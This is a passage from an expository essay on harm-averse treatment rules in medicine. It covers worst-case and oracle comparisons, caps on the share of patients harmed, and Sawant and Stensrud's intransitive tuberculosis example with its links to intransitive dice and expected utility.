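p_a − p_0 ≥ ((u_l − u_g) / u_g) · H_a

This rule becomes that of Richens and colleagues when u_l = (1 + λ)u_g. When u_l exceeds u_g, the rule is weighted towards inaction. A doctor who thinks that failing to save a patient is worse than killing one would set u_l below u_g, and the rule would then be weighted towards treatment.

Because H_a is unknown, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the decision that limits the worst possible loss relative to some other policy. They consider three such policies: never treating, always treating, and the policy of an *oracle* that knows how much harm treatment does. For p_0 = 0.5 and u_l twice as large as u_g, which corresponds to λ = 1, their formulas give these thresholds:

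| Policy used for comparison | Survival rate needed to justify treatment |
|---|---|
| Always treating | 50% |
| The oracle's policy | about 67% |
| Never treating | 75% |

The comparison with never treating is the same as scoring by the greatest possible harm. The comparison with always treating assumes the least possible harm, because withholding treatment then loses the most benefit.

The oracle comparison takes both possible mistakes into account. Suppose again that 60% survive with treatment. A doctor who treats could score as little as 0.2 when the default would have scored 0.5, a loss of 0.3. A doctor who withholds treatment loses at most 0.1, which happens if the treatment is harmless. Withholding has the smaller worst loss, so it is the better choice under this rule. The two worst losses are equal when two thirds survive with treatment.

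A treatment with a 70% survival rate passes two of these tests and fails the third, even though all three use the same data and the same values for harm and benefit. The choice of comparison determines who bears the burden of proof. Comparing with never treating puts the burden on those who favour the treatment, which is natural for a new drug but harder to defend for a long-established one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the rules on right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a catheter into the pulmonary artery. Of the 5,735 intensive-care patients in their data, 2,184 had the procedure. Doctors had not assigned it at random, so the analysis assumes that the recorded characteristics account for their choices. On average the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, but it can also lead to treatment that saves a patient's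 life.

They varied the weight on harm, u_l, from half to twice the weight on benefit, u_g, and looked for the best treatment rules based on a few clinical measurements. With equal weights, up to 6% of all patients might undergo a procedure that harmed them, and more than 18% might miss one that would have saved them. Policies that treated almost nobody reduced the possible share harmed to nearly zero, but up to 25% of patients might then miss a life-saving procedure. Policies that treated almost everybody might harm up to 30%. Estimated mortality was lower with equal weights than at either extreme, so giving harm extra weight reduced the possible harm but increased estimated deaths.

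### A cap on the number harmed

A decision maker can set a limit on harm instead of assigning it a weight. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, start from the principle that nobody should receive a treatment that leaves them worse off than no treatment. They compare a policy that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms nobody. They favour the second, although the first has the larger average effect (20 percentage points against 15), so a rule based on average effects can't enforce their preference.

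Nobody can identify the harmed patients, so Li and colleagues maximise the average outcome while keeping an upper bound on the share harmed below a chosen limit. For patients with given covariates, the bound is the familiar min(p_0, 1 − p_a). They also give a tighter bound, p_0(1 − p_a), which holds if a patient's two outcomes are positively dependent. They prove that, as the data grow, the average outcome under their learned policy approaches the best that any policy within the limit can achieve.

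Their own example shows that, without informative covariates, the cap may not show which policy is more harmful. Suppose that 40% of patients recover untreated. A trial would then find recovery rates of 60% under the first policy and 55% under the second, and either could harm up to 40% of patients. The tighter bound is worse because it ranks the policies wrongly. It caps harm at 16% for the first policy and 18% for the second, although the first harms 30% of patients and the second harms nobody. The assumption behind the tighter bound is false in this population, but the trial wouldn't reveal that.

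Covariates make caps more useful because groups with similar gains can differ in their worst-case harm. Scauda and colleagues show that, when a cap limits total worst-case harm, the best approach is often to rank groups by their average gain divided by their greatest possible harm. In their example, changing treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 successes per hundred people against 40, but the change could harm up to 15 people per hundred in that group and only 5 in the second. The second group therefore ranks higher, with a ratio of 8 against about 3.3.

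A cap also has to allow for sampling error. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) propose treating a new person only if a statistical test gives enough evidence that the treatment won't harm them. The test compares the person with earlier participants who might have been harmed, such as those who had a bad outcome with treatment. In a randomised experiment, this keeps the probability of treating and harming a new person below a chosen level α, for any sample size and without requiring a correct model of the outcomes. They used the method to decide who should receive an AI intervention to weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

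The guarantee limits the share of people harmed among everyone the policy might apply to, including those it doesn't treat. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 5% of people would meet a 5% limit, whatever the treatment did to them. Their own method uses the limit much more efficiently, but the rate of harm can still be high among the few people treated even when the overall rate is low.

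### Whether expected utility is enough

Sawant and Stensrud avoid all of these rules by leaving counterfactual harm out of the decision. They argue that an experiment identifies expected utility, and that ranking actions by it never produces the circular preferences that counting harmed patients can. Expected utility can also account for serious injuries by giving outcomes such as death a very low value. When the outcome is either good or bad, acting whenever benefit is at least as great as harm gives the same decisions as expected utility. The two approaches differ only if harm counts for more than benefit, and then the bounds may not determine which action to choose.

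But many people think harm should count for more. Richens and colleagues cite the principle in medical ethics that a doctor's duty not to harm patients takes precedence over the duty to benefit them. They also note that a claim of negligence requires proof of significant harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the doctor to the driver of a runaway trolley who can save five people by steering into one. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die won't accept that only the number of survivors matters.

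A defender of expected utility might reply that utility can depend on the action as well as the outcome. For example, a death after treatment could count for more than a death without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show why this is not quite the same. Under any utility of this kind, the values of treating the four groups of patients must satisfy

responders + harmed = always survivors + never survivors

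where each term is the gain or loss from treating one patient in that group. If treatment has no cost for the two groups whose outcomes it doesn't change, the right-hand side is zero, and killing a patient must be exactly as bad as saving one is good. Making it worse requires a charge for treating patients whose outcomes treatment doesn't change. A doctor who gave a dying patient a drug that made no difference would then incur a penalty for a death that the drug did not cause.

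So expected utility can't fully express a duty not to injure, but it doesn't follow that doctors should act on such a duty by penalising harm. If treatment 2 has a 15% allergy rate and λ = 1, it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775 and treatment 1 scores 0.8, so the harm-averse doctor chooses treatment 1. If no test can tell patients apart, this choice lowers every patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. A patient who mainly wants to live has good reason to object, and might reasonably release the doctor from the duty by consenting to the risk.

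The case for caution is weaker still when the harm is only a possibility. Under the worst-case rule with λ = 1, a doctor would withhold a treatment that raised survival from 50% to 74%. Twenty-four more patients in every hundred would die than if the doctor treated them all, even though the treatment might not harm anyone.

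## Ranking three or more actions

A doctor with several treatments to choose from might compare them two at a time and keep the less harmful one each time. Sawant and Stensrud show that this procedure can go round in a circle. In their hypothetical example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. There are six possible outcomes, from worst to best:

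1. death from tuberculosis within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis, as before
5. a cure with some side effects
6. a cure without side effects

| Of every six patients | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 dies (outcome 1) | 5 still have latent tuberculosis (outcome 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 3 develop strongly resistant tuberculosis (outcome 2) | 3 recover with side effects (outcome 5) |
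| Weak antibiotics | 5 develop weakly resistant tuberculosis (outcome 3) | 1 recovers without side effects (outcome 6) |

Half of the patients on strong antibiotics develop resistance because the long course makes them nauseous and they don't finish it. One trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment, and a second compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. The hospital switches to a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse.

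### Three comparisons that form a circle

Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only when latent tuberculosis would have become strongly resistant tuberculosis. Three in six patients develop this resistance. Only one in six dies untreated, so at most one of those three would have died without treatment. Two or three patients in six therefore do worse on strong antibiotics, and the other three or four do better.

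Weak antibiotics are worse than strong ones only for patients whom the strong ones would cure and the weak ones would not. Strong antibiotics cure three in six, and weak antibiotics cure at most one of those three, so again two or three do worse on weak antibiotics. Compared with no treatment, however, weak antibiotics harm everyone who goes from latent to weakly resistant tuberculosis. Five in six develop it, and at most one of those five would have died without treatment, so four or five do worse.

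| Comparison | Share who do better on the first option |
|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics against no treatment | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Weak antibiotics against strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| No treatment against weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 |

The hospital would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. The first two comparisons could be exact ties, but only if the patients who do worst on one treatment do best on the other. Sawant and Stensrud regard this as the one exception to the cycle. Even then, no single ranking would fit all three comparisons, because giving no treatment would tie with strong antibiotics, and strong antibiotics would tie with weak ones, but giving no treatment would still beat weak antibiotics.

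Here the data settle the direction of each comparison, and knowing every patient's potential outcomes would not remove the circle. The appendix to the preprint describes a population in which all three shares are exactly two thirds. It contains a misprint in the third group, which would have half of all patients recovering fully on weak antibiotics. With that corrected to match the trials, the population is:

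| Patients in every six | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | outcome 4 | outcome 5 | outcome 6 |
| 2 | outcome 4 | outcome 5 | outcome 3 |
| 2 | outcome 4 | outcome 2 | outcome 3 |
| 1 | outcome 1 | outcome 2 | outcome 3 |

Healthier patients do at least as well as the others on every treatment, so assuming positive dependence doesn't prevent the circle.

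For each patient, the three treatments have a clear order. The circle appears only when we count each patient as a vote. It has the same form as the voting paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

### Treatments as dice

Sawant and Stensrud adapted their example from earlier work on such cycles, including a 1972 paper on probability paradoxes by the statistician Colin Blyth. We can represent each option by a die. The no-treatment die has the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, the strong-antibiotic die has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, and the weak-antibiotic die has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6. If we roll the dice independently, the strong die beats the no-treatment die with probability 7/12, the weak die beats the strong die with probability 7/12, and the no-treatment die beats the weak die with probability 25/36.

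*Intransitive Dice* (Morrison, 2013) reports that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła first noticed this possibility in 1959, in a short note that didn't mention dice. Bradley Efron later invented a set of four dice in which each beats the next with probability 2/3, and Martin Gardner made them famous in a 1970 column.

With three independent dice, the probabilities can't all exceed about 0.618, as Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020) explain in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*. For the tuberculosis patients, the probabilities can all reach 2/3 because one patient's outcomes on different treatments need not be independent. They can't all exceed 2/3, because each patient can gain at no more than two of the three steps in a circle that ends where it began.

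Vuksanovic and Hildebrand's figures imply that a set of winning probabilities picked at random from all those that three independent quantities can produce, without ties, has less than a 4% chance of forming a cycle. This is little guide to how common cycles are in medicine, where the probabilities for real treatments are not picked at random. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that they constructed their example to show the cycle as cleanly as possible.

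### Many small gains and a few large losses

If we score each outcome by its position in the list, from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. The population in the table shows how each option can still beat another. When the hospital switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, four patients in six move up one place and two move down two places. The same happens when it switches from strong to weak antibiotics, and from weak antibiotics back to no treatment. Each switch benefits a majority, but after all three, every patient has their original outcome again.

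The rule goes wrong because it counts how many patients are worse off and ignores by how much. Sawant and Stensrud point out that it treats avoiding death in the first trial and avoiding side effects in the second as equal benefits. If the outcome can only be good or bad, every gain and loss is the same size, and the rule can't produce a cycle.

Giving harm extra weight doesn't solve the problem. In the preprint, Sawant and Stensrud consider a rule that accepts a new treatment only if the number of patients who benefit is at least w times the number harmed. For w between 1 and 2, the trials can't show whether the hospital should make either of the first two switches, and in the population above the circle remains. For w above 2, the hospital makes neither switch. This breaks the circle, but a hospital that starts with either no treatment or strong antibiotics then keeps what it started with.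 Sawant and Stensrud also doubt that the same w suits both trials, because it would give the small harms in one the same weight as the large harms in the other.

Ranking treatments by expected utility, as they prefer, avoids the circle, but the order depends on how we score the outcomes. They give two other scales that keep the six outcomes in the same order:

| Scores for outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
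|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

On the second scale, either kind of cure is much better than any infection, and strong antibiotics rank first. On the third, latent tuberculosis is almost as good as a cure, and the ranking is exactly reversed. Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three options. Expected utility guarantees a consistent ranking, but that ranking depends heavily on the choice of scale.

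### Keeping the default fixed

The hospital judges strong antibiotics against no treatment but weak antibiotics against strong ones, so its default changes with each comparison. Sawant and Stensrud define harm relative to the existing standard of care, which changes whenever a hospital adopts a new treatment.

Richens and colleagues instead measured treatments 1 and 2 against the same default, no treatment. Each action then has one harm figure, and single figures can't form a circle. This is true even if we only count the people harmed. For the population above, the counts are:

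| Default | Harmed by no treatment, per six | Harmed by strong antibiotics, per six | Harmed by weak antibiotics, per six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Each row gives a consistent ranking, but the rankings differ between rows, and whichever action is the default ranks as least harmful. Anyone who uses a fixed default therefore has to justify it. Similarly, *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* (2026) calls counterfactual accounts in general incomplete until they specify which alternative to imagine.

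### Measuring amounts of harm

The circle also disappears if we measure the size of each loss, even if the default keeps changing. The treatment with the lower expected utility is then always the more harmful of the two, and expected utilities can't form a circle. In the tuberculosis example, all three comparisons are ties on the first scale.

This still works if harm counts for more than benefit. Suppose the hospital accepts a switch only if expected utility rises by at least λ times the harm, as under the harm-penalised utility. If it accepts switches from a to b and from b to c, it will also accept a direct switch from a to c. The direct switch raises expected utility by the sum of the two separate rises, and nobody can lose more in it than in the two separate switches combined, so the total rise is still at least λ times the harm.

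Sawant and Stensrud's objection therefore works against pairwise counting but not against every counterfactual measure. They list Richens and colleagues among those who use the counting definition, but Richens and colleagues weight each loss by its size.

If we measure amounts of harm, the trials may no longer be enough to rank the actions. With no treatment as the default, weak antibiotics certainly harm more people than strong ones, four or five in six compared with two or three. But on the first scale, each patient harmed by strong antibiotics loses two points, while each patient harmed by weak ones loses one. The total loss per six patients is four to six points for strong antibiotics and four to five for weak ones, so either could be more harmful.

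This measure also requires a cardinal scale of welfare, which shows how much better one outcome is than another. On the third scale, strong antibiotics harm half as many people as weak ones in the population above but do more total harm, 14 points per six patients against 12. Expected utility also requires a cardinal scale, so this requirement is no reason to prefer expected utility to counterfactual harm.

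### A reply from decision theory

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the cycle comes from treating one decision as three separate ones. They define preferences over all of a patient's potential outcomes together with the action taken, and prove that these counterfactual preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty, which rule out cycles. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is then a different option from choosing them over weak antibiotics, so the three comparisons don't contradict each other.

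This is formally correct, but the hospital still doesn't know which treatment to give. For that, Koch and colleagues recommend a single utility function that covers all three potential outcomes. For example, we could give each option one point for every alternative it beats for a given patient, and average over patients. Each option has a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. In the population above, all three options score 1.

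A drawback of this method, which Koch and colleagues acknowledge, is that the preference between two options can depend on a third. If a patient's outcomes on the three options are independent, as with the dice, giving no treatment scores about 1.11, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89. Giving no treatment ranks first, but if we take weak antibiotics off the list, strong antibiotics rank first. The hospital would have to decide which treatments belong on the list, and whether to include ones it can't offer.

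Koch and colleagues also adapt earlier results from economics to show that pairwise comparisons can never form a circle if and only if the utility of an option is the sum of a value for its own outcome and a term that is the same whichever of the two options one chooses. Subtracting a multiple of the amount of harm, measured against the other option, meets this condition, but counting who does better fails it when there are more than two levels of outcome.

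### Why the default needs a reason

A consistent ranking can still be a bad one if the default is arbitrary. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrate this with Russian roulette. A player holds a six-chamber gun and may switch to a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have survived with probability 5/42. A player who gives such a death twice the weight of a life saved will refuse to switch, even though the seven-chamber gun is safer. By the same calculation, this player would refuse every one-bullet gun with fewer than eleven chambers.

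Koch and colleagues answer that the same numbers look reasonable in a court. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and 6/7 would if the judge required cash bail. A judge might still choose release, because causing harm through state coercion seems worse than failing to prevent an arrest. The judge has a moral reason to treat release as the default, whereas the six-chamber gun is the default only because the player happened to be holding it.

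In medicine, the usual reason for giving harm extra weight is the maxim "first, do no harm". Mikhaeil argues in *The Application Matters* (2026) that the maxim can't support this. It isn't in the Hippocratic Oath, and the closest Hippocratic text tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads that as a commitment to the individual patient, not as a constraint on choosing the optimal treatment. He would leave patients and their doctors to weigh benefits and risks. Patients could then decide how much weight to give harm, but a patient who gave it twice the weight of benefit would still need a reason to use one treatment rather than another as the baseline for measuring harm.
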